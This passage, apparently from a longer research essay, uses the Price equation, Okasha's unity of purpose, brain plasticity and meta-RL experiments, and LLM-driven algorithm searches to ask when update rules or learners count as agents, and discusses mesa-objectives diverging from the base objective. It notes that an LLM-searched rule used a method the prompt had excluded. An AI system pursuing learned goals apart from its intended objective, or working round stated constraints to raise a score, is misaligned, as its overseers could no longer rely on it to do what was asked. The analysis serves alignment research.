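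Speed can't distinguish VeLO from plain gradient descent once meta-training is over, because neither update rule changes after that, even though gradient descent is a one-line formula and VeLO is a set of LSTMs that nobody fully understands. The fastest process in a system also may not be a learner. *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2023) points out that its equations involve three timescales, because the random process that supplies the data has its own. In reinforcement learning, this process could be the changing state of a game, which doesn't optimize anything.

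The more agent-like process can be either the faster or the slower one. In the bandit experiments, the slow process was a standard training algorithm, and the fast one, the network's play within an episode, came closest to passing Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test. When an engineer tries five learning rates and keeps the best, the slow process is a person with plans and preferences, and the fast one is gradient descent. The slow process would also be an agent if an AI agent did the engineer's job.

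## Can levels of selection tell one optimizer from another?

Another way to separate an outer loop from the system it shapes is to ask which things compete and which get copied. Biologists hold that natural selection can act on cells and on whole animals at the same time. If outer and inner loops were levels of selection like these, one could classify an update rule by the level at which it competes, regardless of how fast it changes.

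### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population evolves as long as all three hold.

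Under these conditions, inheritance can be genetic or cultural, and nothing has to be in short supply. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth are under selection if one divides faster. The individuals don't have to be organisms. In experiments that Lewontin describes, RNA molecules multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and copying errors produced a variant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1.

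Selection can also act at several levels at once. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a cell can carry a mixture of normal particles and "red" mutant ones. The mutants take over inside the cell, so selection among particles favours them, but a mould with only mutants dies, so selection among organisms favours the normal type. Some gene variants in mice are under selection at three levels. They get into more than their share of sperm, they kill or sterilise animals with two copies, and the sterilising ones can wipe out a small population in which every animal has two copies. Lewontin admitted that biologists had almost no direct evidence for most of the other claims about selection above or below the individual.

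Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, builds on this tradition but treats the conditions as matters of degree. O'Connor's review *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2012) lists Godfrey-Smith's scales, which include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how strongly individuals compete, and how far reproductive success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on outside events such as lightning strikes. O'Connor objects that one number per scale can hide too much, but finds the scheme useful for thinking about borderline cases.

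### Two groups of four learners

Suppose some learners help their group at a cost to themselves. There are two groups of four, the first with three cooperators and the second with one. Each learner leaves a number of copies, its fitness, given by

fitness = 1 + 6 × (share of cooperators in its group) − (1 if it cooperates)

Everyone in the group gets the benefit, but only cooperators pay.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
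|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Fitness of a defector | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Average fitness | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| Share of cooperators afterwards | 13.5/19 = 0.711 | 1.5/9 = 0.167 |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises across all the learners, from 4 in 8 (0.50) to 15 in 28 (0.536), because the group with more cooperators leaves more than twice as many copies as the other.

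The Price equation separates the two effects. As Lehtonen explains in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, Price himself produced a version that divides selection into a part between groups and a part within them:

average fitness × change in share = Cov(group fitness, group share) + average over groups of Cov(fitness, cooperation)

Cov is the covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to rise together. This form assumes that copies behave exactly like their parents.

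The first term compares the groups. Group 1's average fitness is 1.25 above the overall average of 3.5, and its share of cooperators is 0.25 above the overall 0.5. Group 2 is below both averages by the same amounts, so the term is 1.25 × 0.25 = +0.3125. The second term compares learners within a group, counting a cooperator as 1 and a defector as 0. In group 1, each cooperator is 0.25 below the group's average fitness and 0.25 above its average cooperation, while the defector is 0.75 above the average fitness and 0.75 below the average cooperation. Multiplying the two differences for each learner and averaging the four products gives −0.1875, and group 2 gives the same figure. The two terms add up to 0.125, and dividing by 3.5 gives the rise of 0.036.

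### Dividing the same change differently

Contextual analysis, a prominent alternative to the Price equation, predicts each learner's fitness from its own behaviour and the make-up of its group. The fitness formula is already known here, so we can read off the effects, which are −1 for cooperating and 6 for the group's share of cooperators. Multiplying each effect by the variance of its variable (the average squared distance from the mean) gives −1 × 0.25 = −0.25 for the individual part and 6 × 0.0625 = +0.375 for the group part. The total is still 0.125, but both parts are larger in magnitude than in the Price equation.

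The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha has argued that the Price equation and contextual analysis each have problem cases. Suppose cooperating gave a learner one extra copy, whatever its group was like. Group 1 would still have the higher average fitness, so the Price equation would give a between-group term of 0.0625, although the grouping made no difference. Contextual analysis would show no group effect. Now suppose both groups always leave the same total number of copies, and cooperators get a larger share of their own group's total. The Price equation's between-group term is then zero, but contextual analysis shows a group effect, because a cooperator leaves fewer copies when its group contains more cooperators.

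In software, one can also switch off a level of selection. If a program cut both groups back to four members after each round, the groups would no longer compete, and the overall share of cooperators would fall to 0.439, the average of 0.711 and 0.167. By this measure, competition between the groups adds 0.097 to the final share. The Price equation gives 0.089 for the same contribution, and contextual analysis gives 0.107. How much an outer level contributed therefore depends on what it is compared with.

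The levels themselves can also be unclear. Only the learners reproduce in this example. If a program copied whole groups, one could measure a group's fitness by counting its daughter groups instead of averaging the fitness of its members. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a buffalo herd that grows and then splits, which could be reproduction by the herd or only by the buffalo.

### Which outer loops select?

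Population-based training (PBT) meets Lewontin's conditions. Its learners differ in their parameters and hyperparameters, the program copies learners based on their scores, and each copy starts with its parent's parameters. Those parameters include whatever the parent learned in training. This still counts as inheritance because Lewontin's conditions allow any mechanism for it.

A learner may count as reproducing even if a separate program does the copying, since Godfrey-Smith describes similar cases in nature. A retrovirus such as HIV contributes no material to its offspring, which the infected cell builds according to the virus's genetic sequence. He calls this formal reproduction, and retroviruses clearly evolve. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold. He doubts that this is reproduction, because the prion only reshapes a protein that already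 existed. PBT also writes over an existing learner, but it replaces all the parameters, so the result is closer to a new individual.

A new learner can inherit the environment of the one it replaces, though. In the game that Krueger and colleagues used, a copy of a cooperator that replaces a defector scores −1 on its first step, because the previous move in that environment was a defection. On Godfrey-Smith's scales, success in this game depends less on a learner's own traits than it would in a game where earlier moves didn't affect later scores.

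The inner loop in that game isn't a second level of selection, because REINFORCE changes one learner at a time and copies nothing. It is more like growth than reproduction. The full Price equation has a term for change between parent and copy, which can represent the inner loop's effect. For example, five learners that cooperate with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have an average of 0.7. If PBT copies the last learner over the first, the average rises to 0.78. If REINFORCE then lowers every probability by 0.05, the average falls to 0.73. Selection contributed +0.08 and the inner loop −0.05, so the two processes have opposite effects, as the two levels do in the mould.

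A meta-gradient through a single learner doesn't select at either level. When the learning rate in the first worked example went from 0.1 to 0.46, no other rates competed with it, and nothing made copies. Calling the change "selection" because it followed a score is an analogy. Evolution strategies, which trained Celo2, are a borderline case, because they blend the rules they try instead of keeping the winners. The program search in *AutoML-Zero* is a much clearer example of selection.

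Having many learners isn't enough either. DiscoRL's outer loop never copies its more successful agents, and they all share one meta-network, so there are no competing rules to select between.

When competing models are all trained with the same frozen learned optimizer, the optimizer is part of their environment. Suppose a company trains a hundred models with VeLO and keeps the best ones. VeLO influences which models do well, but it is the same for all of them. A trait that doesn't vary has zero covariance with fitness, so this competition can't select for or against VeLO. VeLO does compete if engineers then choose between it and Muon for their next project, and copies of the more popular optimizer spread. Its fitness is then how widely it is adopted, which may depend on speed and ease of use as well as final loss.

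Whether VeLO counts as a competitor therefore depends on the population one looks at. The scheme also fits many gradient-based outer loops only by analogy, so it can't give a general way to distinguish base optimizers from the systems they produce.

### Selection without goals

Even clear evidence of selection doesn't show which systems have goals. The RNA variant in the test tube competes and passes on its advantage, but nobody would say it wants to multiply. Lion came from a program search, but it has nowhere to store an objective. The bandit-playing network did best on Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, even though its training adjusted one set of weights and didn't need a population of competing networks.

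Selecting by a score doesn't necessarily raise the average score. In the example with two groups, a group's average fitness is 1 + 5 × its share of cooperators. Defectors leave more copies than cooperators in the same group at every stage, so selection within group 1 lowers that share from 0.75 to 0.711. If the next generation played by the same rules, its average fitness would be 4.55 instead of 4.75, and both cooperators and defectors would have lower fitness than before.

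In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha concluded that the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness has no theoretical justification. According to Wilson's review, Okasha thinks that describing the products of selection as agents is often justified, but that describing the process of selection as an agent often leads to confusion. Unlike natural selection, an outer loop has a meta-objective that someone wrote down. But that objective only determines how the loop compares its candidates, and it doesn't follow that the whole process behaves like an agent pursuing it.

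### Unity of purpose

Okasha proposes a further condition, which he calls unity of purpose, for the products of selection. An organism is agent-like only if its different traits "have evolved because of their contributions to a single overall goal", namely its fitness.

Okasha (2022) explains why the condition matters in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Functions belong to traits, but goals belong to the whole organism. For example, a meerkat's warning behaviour has a function, but the meerkat itself wants to warn its companions. Moving from the functions of an organism's traits to a goal of the organism makes sense only if those functions work together.

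An organism's genes and behaviour don't always serve the organism's own goal. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm with a Y chromosome. This helps the X chromosome to spread but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep, but the ant dies if it is eaten. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant does serves the ant's own goal would misunderstand its behaviour. Okasha argues that most organisms can be treated as agents because they have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict. In fair meiosis, for example, each of two gene variants gets into half of the sperm or eggs, so neither can spread by getting more than its share.

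Unity of purpose doesn't establish that anything literally has a goal. A cactus's spines help it survive, and biologists can describe the cactus as protecting itself, but it has no beliefs or desires. Such a description is likely to help when Okasha's condition is met. In a reply to Okasha, Gardner (2019) defends such descriptions on the grounds that people are much better at some logical problems when the problems are about agents with goals. That is a good reason to use agent descriptions to come up with predictions about an update rule, but the predictions still need testing.

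Wilson objects that the condition is either too strict or too weak. Hardly any organism passes if a single trait that evolved for another reason breaks the unity, but if some disunity is acceptable, the condition rarely rules out an agent description. For example, mitochondrial genes make some plants male-sterile. Okasha says that sterility can be a goal of those genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that one could equally say that the plant "tolerates" it. People also have conflicting aims, and we still treat them as agents. This is a fair objection to using the condition as a sharp test, but it is still useful to ask whether the parts of a system came about through success by the same score.

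### When the rule and the learner have different histories

Population-based training (PBT) copies a learner's parameters and learning rate in one operation. The learning rate can spread only if the learner using it scores well, so neither can gain by harming the other. By Okasha's condition, the learner and its learning rate together are a reasonable candidate to be described as an agent.

The rest of the update rule doesn't share that history. In Krueger and colleagues' game, PBT never varied the REINFORCE formula, which kept pushing the learners towards defection. So "trying to cooperate" describes what PBT copied better than it describes a learner together with its whole update rule.

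The RL² networks, which merge the update rule and the policy, came from ordinary reinforcement learning, not selection in Lewontin's sense. But if the condition also covers parts trained for the same score, these networks are more unified than a PBT learner with a hand-written update rule.

VeLO and the models it trains are selected separately. The outer loop adjusted VeLO to produce a low final loss on the training tasks. The owner of a model trained with VeLO may keep or discard that model for a different reason, such as its accuracy on rare cases. VeLO and the model then share a purpose only to the extent that these criteria agree.

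This resembles the ant and the fluke in that a process with a different history controls what the learner becomes. The difference is that flukes that get their ants eaten leave more offspring, whereas a frozen optimizer's weights stay the same whatever happens to the models it trains. VeLO and its user can be mismatched, but VeLO isn't under continuing selection to exploit the models.

That would change if separate outer loops kept selecting the rules and the learners by different scores. Suppose one loop copies update rules according to the loss after 100 steps, while another copies learners according to the loss after 20,000. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the first loop would favour rules that shrink the learning rate too early. Such rules could keep spreading even though the learners they train end up doing badly, much as the sperm-killing genes spread at the fly's expense. Treating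 a learner and its update rule as one agent would then be misleading.

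## What does the brain show about learned learning rules and agency?

In animals, the learner and its update rule do share a history of selection. The rules by which a mouse's brain changes with experience come from the same genome as the rest of the mouse, and they spread when mice with them have more offspring. Brains are therefore a much older example of learned update rules than VeLO, and they belong to creatures that uncontroversially have goals.

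### How synapses change

A synapse is a connection from one neuron to another, and its strength w determines how much a spike in the first neuron affects the second. A plasticity rule changes w using signals available at the synapse. The oldest proposal, from Donald Hebb in 1949, is that a synapse strengthens when both neurons are active together:

change in w = c × activity of sending neuron × activity of receiving neuron

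Later rules also depend on the order of the spikes. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* (Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version. A spike in the sending neuron changes w by α + κ × y, and a spike in the receiving neuron changes it by β + γ × x, where x is a fading trace of the sending neuron's recent spikes and y is the same for the receiving neuron. Suppose α and β are zero, γ is 0.1 and κ is −0.1. If the sending neuron fires first and x has faded to 0.6 when the receiving neuron fires, w rises by 0.06. In the opposite order, with y at 0.6, w falls by 0.06. *Conditions for replay of neuronal assemblies* (2026) notes that researchers have found rules of this kind in the brain, as well as symmetric and anti-Hebbian ones.

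These rules contain nothing about whether the result was good for the animal. Three-factor rules add a signal for that, usually identified with dopamine:

change in w = c × x × y × R

R is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this product among the terms available to its search for plasticity rules, and takes the average of the last 20 rewards as the expected reward. If 12 of the last 20 trials gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave nothing, the expected reward is 0.6, so R is 0.4 after a reward and −0.6 without one. With c at 0.1, x at 0.6 and y at 0.5, the synapse gains 0.012 or loses 0.018. Dopamine gates the change in the sense that when a reward is fully expected, R is zero and the synapse stays the same however active its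 neurons were. The traces are needed because rewards arrive after the spikes that led to them are over.

### Searching for the brain's rules

Experiments on single synapses reveal only some of the rules that brains use. *The diversity of the plasticitome* (Chou, Dudek and colleagues, 2026) points out that research has concentrated for decades on a handful of connection types. Several groups have therefore turned to outer loops, which search for rules that give a simulated network some chosen ability. In *Evolving to learn*, Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) evolved short formulas for learning rules. When the network received target signals, the search rediscovered efficient forms of gradient descent. In another setting, it found several spike-timing rules that worked equally well.

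Confavreux and colleagues used an evolution strategy to search for learning rules in networks of about 5,000 to 10,000 simulated neurons. One task was familiarity detection, in which the network should respond more strongly to a familiar stimulus than to a new one. Two searches from the same starting point found rules that both worked but reacted differently to the same pairs of spikes. Some regularities remained, such as a tendency in all the searches for a higher α to go with a lower β.

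More flexible rules scored well on familiarity, but most neurons in the resulting networks were either silent or firing in unrealistically regular patterns, because the loss didn't penalise this. Other outer loops have the same kind of problem. Confavreux and colleagues had automated the choice of rule, but they ended up tuning the loss by hand. Some of the flexible rules also worked less well in runs longer than those used in the search, a weakness VeLO shares.

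Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025), in *Memory by a thousand rules*, searched for sets of four learning rules, one for each combination of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They selected the sets only for keeping networks stable and found thousands, which almost unavoidably also produced simple forms of memory, such as detecting novelty. Confavreux (2025), in *Memory as a byproduct of stability through hysteresis*, explains that the connections settle into a stable state that depends on past inputs, leaving a trace of them that lasts from seconds to hours. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* stability and selection *of* memory. A biologist who found such a rule in an animal and saw that it stored memories could easily be wrong about why it evolved.

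Ye and colleagues ran the largest of these searches, on a model of the mouse's visual cortex with 3,000 neurons and 289 types of connection. The model had to detect whether an image had changed, and guessing would be right half the time. They evolved 4,000 rules over 150 generations and kept 70 that combined good performance with realistic activity. The best of these scored 71.9%, and its formula included a reward term. But 34 of the 70 shared a formula in which a synapse changes whenever the sending neuron fires, regardless of the reward or what the receiving neuron does. The best rule of this kind scored 70.3%.

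A rule that never receives the reward can therefore train a network for a rewarded task almost as well as one that does. Each type of connection had its own coefficient, so the outer loop could store a lot about the task in those numbers. This helps explain both that result and why the evolved rules needed only 100 training trials, while Adam needed nearly 5,000 times as many samples to reach a similar accuracy. The comparison leaves out the roughly 600,000 evaluations that the outer loop had already made on the same kinds of task, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that their rules are better algorithms. They suggest that some innate abilities may come from plasticity rules that make a particular behaviour very easy to learn, as well as from wiring that is complete at birth.

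### What to inherit and what to learn

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated organisms whose brains had 20 switches. Only one of about a million possible settings was useful, and getting 19 switches right was no better than getting none right. Selection alone therefore can't favor any organism over another until one hits the right setting by luck.

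Each gene set its switch correctly, set it wrongly or left it open. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, the chances were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. An organism had 1,000 trials in its life to guess the settings of its open switches, and its fitness was

fitness = 1 + 19 × (trials left after finding the right setting) / 1,000

An organism with any switch set wrongly can never succeed, so its fitness is 1. Only about 3 in 1,000 organisms start without a wrong switch. If ten of an organism's switches are open and the rest are right, there are 1,024 settings to try, and its fitness averages 7.9. With nine open switches, the average is 11.6. Learning therefore lets selection favor each additional switch that the genes set correctly, although offspring inherit nothing that their parents learned.

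In the simulation, the wrong settings soon became rare, but many switches stayed open. Under the fitness formula, an organism with five open switches already has an average fitness of 19.4, and one born with every switch set correctly has 20, so there is little selection pressure to fix the last few.

Hinton and Nowlan's world never changed. In a changing one, it can be a mistake to inherit a fixed behaviour, but learning has costs too. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this trade-off with a bandit that has one safe arm, which always pays 0, and one risky arm. The risky arm's average payout is drawn anew for each lifetime from a bell curve centred on −1, so it is usually the worse choice. An agent that tries the risky arm n times and then commits to the better-looking arm for the rest of a lifetime of T pulls can expect

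total reward = −n + average of (T − n) × μ × P(the agent picks the risky arm)

where μ is the risky arm's true average.

Suppose the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 and a single pull reveals μ exactly. The risky arm is then better in 16% of lifetimes, and knowing μ adds an average of 0.083 per remaining pull. A trial pull loses 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only in lifetimes of more than about 13 pulls. An agent with 10 pulls should therefore never try the risky arm, while one with 100 should. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the risky arm is so rarely better that even 100 pulls are too few to justify a trial. Noisy payouts also make trials less worthwhile, because the agent needs more of them to estimate μ.

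Evolution should therefore fix a behaviour when it is best in nearly every lifetime, or when learning a better one would take too long to be worthwhile. Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² networks on the same bandits, and the networks learned whether to explore roughly as the theory predicted. Close to the boundary, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points split into one group that explored and another that never tried the risky arm. Two species under the same pressures could presumably diverge in the same way. In a maze, networks trained for short lives went straight to a small reward that was always in the same place, while those trained for longer lives explored for larger ones. The networks did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one used in training.

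### Learning inside the prefrontal cortex

Together, these pieces give a three-layer picture of the brain. Evolution shapes plasticity rules and innate rewards, and the rewards can differ from fitness for the same reason as in the optimal reward problem. Plasticity and reward then train the synapses over days and years. Finally, the trained circuits learn within a task through changes in their activity alone, as an RL² network does.

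Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed the third layer in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). On their theory, dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it, and the activity of this network becomes a second, faster learning algorithm. They supported the theory by comparing simulations with earlier experiments on people and animals. In one two-stage decision task, they trained a network with a simple rule that builds no model of the task. The trained network behaved as if it planned with such a model, even with its weights frozen. These results show that the theory could account for the data, but other mechanisms might too.

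In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) intervened directly in the brains of mice. The mice chose between licking left and licking right for water. One side was more likely to be loaded with a reward, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.525 and 0.175. The probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials, so the mice had to keep track of recent rewards to do well. They got better at this over many daily sessions, so they were learning how to learn within a session.

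To separate the two kinds of learning, Hattori and colleagues put a light-activated protein in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. When light shines on it, the protein blocks the strengthening of synapses but leaves earlier changes intact. In another group of mice, they used light to silence that region.

| Intervention in the orbitofrontal cortex | Mice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
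| Block plasticity during all 30 training sessions | 5, and 5 controls | Slower improvement across sessions |
| Block plasticity in trained mice, every other session | 5 | No detectable change |
| Silence activity on about 13% of trials in trained mice | 6, and 5 controls | Choices on those trials largely stopped depending on past rewards |

In the first experiment, the two groups performed alike for five sessions and then diverged clearly. In the third, when the region was silent, the mice fell back on a habitual preference for one side rather than choosing at random.

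This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between a network and some recordings, because each intervention affected one kind of learning and had little or no effect on the other. But blocking plasticity only delayed the learning, the finding of no change rests on five mice, and Hattori and colleagues can't rule out other forms of plasticity that their protein doesn't block.

The recovery after silencing also fits the theory imperfectly. A recurrent network that stores its experience only in its activity should lose that experience when the activity stops. But the mice used their reward history again on the following trials, so some record of it must have survived, perhaps in other regions. Hattori and colleagues think other regions help maintain and update the values. The orbitofrontal cortex may be needed to use what the mouse has learned in a session, even if it isn't the only region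 that stores it.

*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from external actions to mental ones. Before it commits to a choice, the paper's network can take a "mental" action, such as recalling a past experience, for a small penalty. The network learned during training which option to consider next and when to stop, and it could still do both with its weights frozen. Its activity alternated between the values of two options, much as activity in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex does, and both alternated more before wrong choices. This evidence is only a similarity between activity patterns, but a network that selects what to think about is closer to most people's idea of an agent than a synapse is.

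### Which layer is the base optimizer?

Writers on AI safety often use the brain as a precedent for what training might produce, but they disagree about which biological process corresponds to training. Hubinger and colleagues treated evolution as the base optimizer. The AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner prefer to compare training to the learning that happens within a lifetime.

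| | Hubinger and colleagues | Byrnes, Pope and Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Natural selection | Plasticity within a lifetime |
| Base objective | Genetic fitness | Innate reward |
| What it produces | The human brain | A person's learned values and habits |
| Place of evolution | The training process | The designer of the training process |

The argument for the first pairing is that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people pursue food, friendship and many other things but rarely gene copies as such. They even use contraception knowing what it does. Hubinger and colleagues add that working out how every action affects fitness would be hopelessly difficult, so selection favours brains that pursue simpler things that used to go along with fitness.

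Byrnes objected in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that the pairing assumes the outer loop does nearly all of the design. He expected people to write the learning algorithm and use automated search to tune parts of it, because an outer loop has to run a whole lifetime of learning to test each candidate. Training an AI system would then be more like a child growing up than like human evolution. DiscoRL weakens this objection somewhat, since its outer loop found a central part of the learning rule, but people still designed the agent's architecture, the form of its loss and the outer loop.

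Pope's objection, in essays from 2023 that include *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is that evolution adjusts a genome once per generation and can't pass on the synaptic changes an individual acquires through learning. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the trained model's parameters directly. Pope also argues that modern people were trained in today's environment, rather than being ancestral humans "deployed" in a new one. Someone who loves ice cream today, for example, ate it as a child and found it rewarding.

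A defender of the first pairing can accept all this and still point to the sweet taste. The child's brain treated sugar as rewarding because sugar was scarce and useful to the child's ancestors. That innate reward was fixed in one environment and now operates in another, and learning in childhood does not change its origin. The analogy requires only a process that selects by one criterion and produces creatures that pursue something else, so evolution does not have to edit synapses for the analogy to work.

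The second pairing has its own mismatch. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this needn't produce an agent that wants reward. People who have never taken heroin can know that it would be intensely rewarding and refuse it for that reason. If innate reward is the base objective, these people's learned objective differs from it. Pope and Turner find this encouraging, because most people end up caring about things in the world, such as their families, and not about the reward signal in their own brains. But evolution took a very long time to shape people's innate rewards, and neuroscientists can't yet write them down, so an engineer with a reward function of a few lines can't assume the same outcome.

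### Where human goals come from

The two pairings describe different gaps in the same sequence. One is between fitness and innate reward, as the taste for sugar shows, and the other is between innate reward and what a person comes to want. Calling only one of them "the" gap between base objective and mesa-objective leaves out the other.

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that the second gap has to exist because most of a person's concepts are learned, so the genome can't specify which neurons will one day represent "my children" or "honesty". It can more easily specify crude triggers, such as sugar on the tongue. On this view, evolution could hardly have made people want genetic fitness directly, since nobody had the concept until recently. Byrnes agrees that most of the brain learns from scratch but gives innate circuits a larger role. He says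 the brainstem and hypothalamus have their own simple detectors for things like faces or slithering movement, and these guide the learning of more abstract wants.

Lange and Sprekeler's result fits both accounts. A fear that has to work the first time may well be fixed, while loyalty to a particular friend has to be learned. How much of human motivation is fixed and how much is learned is an empirical question that experiments on mice licking for water can't settle. It seems safe to say that neither evolution's criterion nor the innate reward is simply copied into a person's goals.

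### An evolved rule that isn't an agent

Evolved learning rules helped make people agents, but that doesn't make the rules agents. Suppose someone reversed the dopamine signal at a synapse that follows the three-factor rule. The synapse would keep weakening after unexpected rewards and strengthening after disappointments, just as gradient descent would keep increasing the loss if its steps were reversed. The rule on its own therefore fails Kenton and colleagues' test. The mouse passes because it changes sides when the better side changes.

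Some learning rules in the brain do adjust to their consequences, however. Sugiyama, Schweighofer and Izawa (2023), in *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process*, had 80 people reach for targets while a cursor showed their hand about 5° away from its real position. The motor system corrects for such errors without deliberate effort, according to

new memory = α × old memory + β × error

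where α is how much it retains and β is its learning rate. On the next reach, participants received a score linked to money. For some, the score was better the more their movement had shifted, and for others it was better the less it had shifted. When bad scores cost money, both α and β came to differ between the two groups in the expected direction. When scores could only bring gains, only α did. The researchers measured this on separate trials without scores, so the participants' way of learning had changed and not just their behaviour when money was at stake.

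Here a learning process responded when learning itself began to have bad effects, which is close to what the adaptation test requires. But the formula for the motor memory didn't do this alone, because in Sugiyama and colleagues' model a second, fixed rule adjusts α and β according to reward. The system that adapts is again the combination, most of which is inside one person in this case.

The precedent also covers only a narrow range of rules. The plasticity rules in these experiments and simulations mostly have a few terms and use signals from two neurons and perhaps dopamine. Such rules are too simple to contain a plan, so human agents are evidence that an update rule doesn't need goals to produce a learner that has them. They are not evidence about what a large learned rule with its own memory, such as VeLO, might contain.

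## What changes when an AI agent designs the training of another system?

Unlike the brain's plasticity rules, an AI agent that trains other systems can make a plan and often writes it down. Such an agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Language models also help design training in a more limited way, by proposing changes to a program while a fixed procedure selects which ones to keep.

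### Language models inside a fixed loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs and their scores. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), in each cycle the system picks a promising program, asks a language model to edit it, runs the new version in isolation and records its score. The search in *AutoML-Zero* worked similarly, but its changes were random.

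In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. One family of these algorithms keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the player's actual policy. The next policy gives each action a probability in proportion to its positive regret, so totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The final strategy is an average of the policies used along the way. AlphaEvolve could rewrite the code for all these steps. The researchers prompted the language model to reduce exploitability, the average amount players could gain by switching to their best reply.

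Li and colleagues scored the programs on four small games and kept fourteen others for testing. On 15 of the 18 games, the winning program had the lowest exploitability of all the algorithms compared. The researchers then removed its parts one at a time. Without the part that tracks how much the regrets fluctuate, exploitability was typically about seven times higher on the training games but only 7% higher on the test games. A much shorter version with just three of the discovered changes was about six times worse than the full program on the training games and 24% better on the test games.

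The language model had therefore overfitted its rule to the training games, as outer loops without language models also do. People had to work out which parts of the rule mattered. One of the three useful changes leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. The comparison runs lasted 1,000 iterations, so the 500-iteration cutoff may be fitted to the length of the runs as much as to the games.

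### From prompt to selected rule

The search in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* starts by prompting a language model to invent a completely new reinforcement-learning algorithm. The prompt describes the tasks, fixes the agent's network size and optimizer, and rules out the standard methods, including bootstrapping. A second prompt turns the idea into Python code.

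The program then trains agents with the new rule on five tasks, using five random seeds for each. For each task, it takes the best score each agent reached during training, averages these over the seeds and rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1. In MountainCar, for example, the agent has to drive a car out of a valley and loses one point per step. If −200 counts as 0 and −110 as 1, an average of −128 becomes 72/90 = 0.8. The rule's fitness is the mean of the five rescaled scores.

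A new rule joins the population if its fitness is at least the population's average, and it replaces the weakest member. To get more candidates, the program usually shows the language model an existing rule with its training record, scores and error messages, and asks for a rewrite of one major part that would fix the visible weaknesses. In 35% of cases it asks for a combination of two rules instead. It picks the first parent by fitness and favours second parents with a high value of

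0.5 × fitness + 0.5 × difference between the two programs' texts

A rule that is nearly a copy of the first parent, with a fitness of 0.6 and a difference of 0.1, gets a score of 0.35. A weaker rule that differs more from the first parent, with a fitness of 0.5 and a difference of 0.7, gets 0.6 and is more likely to become the second parent.

Each of the ten generations took about 30 hours on four GPUs. The best rules written by GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69, and those by Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.37 to 0.47. The researchers kept the best rule from each of the two GPT-5.2 runs and tuned its numerical settings within ranges that a language model suggested.

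One of the two winners, CG-FPD, trains an agent to copy a planner. It learns a model of the task, uses it to simulate many short sequences of actions, and scores them by predicted reward. It then refines the better sequences and moves the agent's policy towards their first actions. Once trained, the agent acts without planning. The search is written in readable code, so the update rule clearly contains a search by an explicit criterion, which nobody has been able to establish for VeLO.

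In MountainCar, CG-FPD scored −105.8 and PPO scored −128.1. On two tasks that the search had not used, CG-FPD beat PPO 248 to 95 at making a simulated swimmer move, but lost 1,604 to 3,163 at making a two-legged robot walk. These scores are from the best point in training, and agents often did worse later.

CG-FPD refines its sequences with the cross-entropy method, although the first prompt had excluded cross-entropy methods by name. The prompt for rewriting rules did not repeat that exclusion, and the fitness score measured only reward. Instructions influence what the language model proposes, but a loop like this keeps or discards proposals based on their score.

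### Handing over the whole procedure

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more to decide. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained only to continue text into a useful assistant. Each agent received one of four small base models and had ten hours on one GPU, with internet access, to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. It got no training data or starter code, and had to choose the data, method and settings itself before submitting a trained model.

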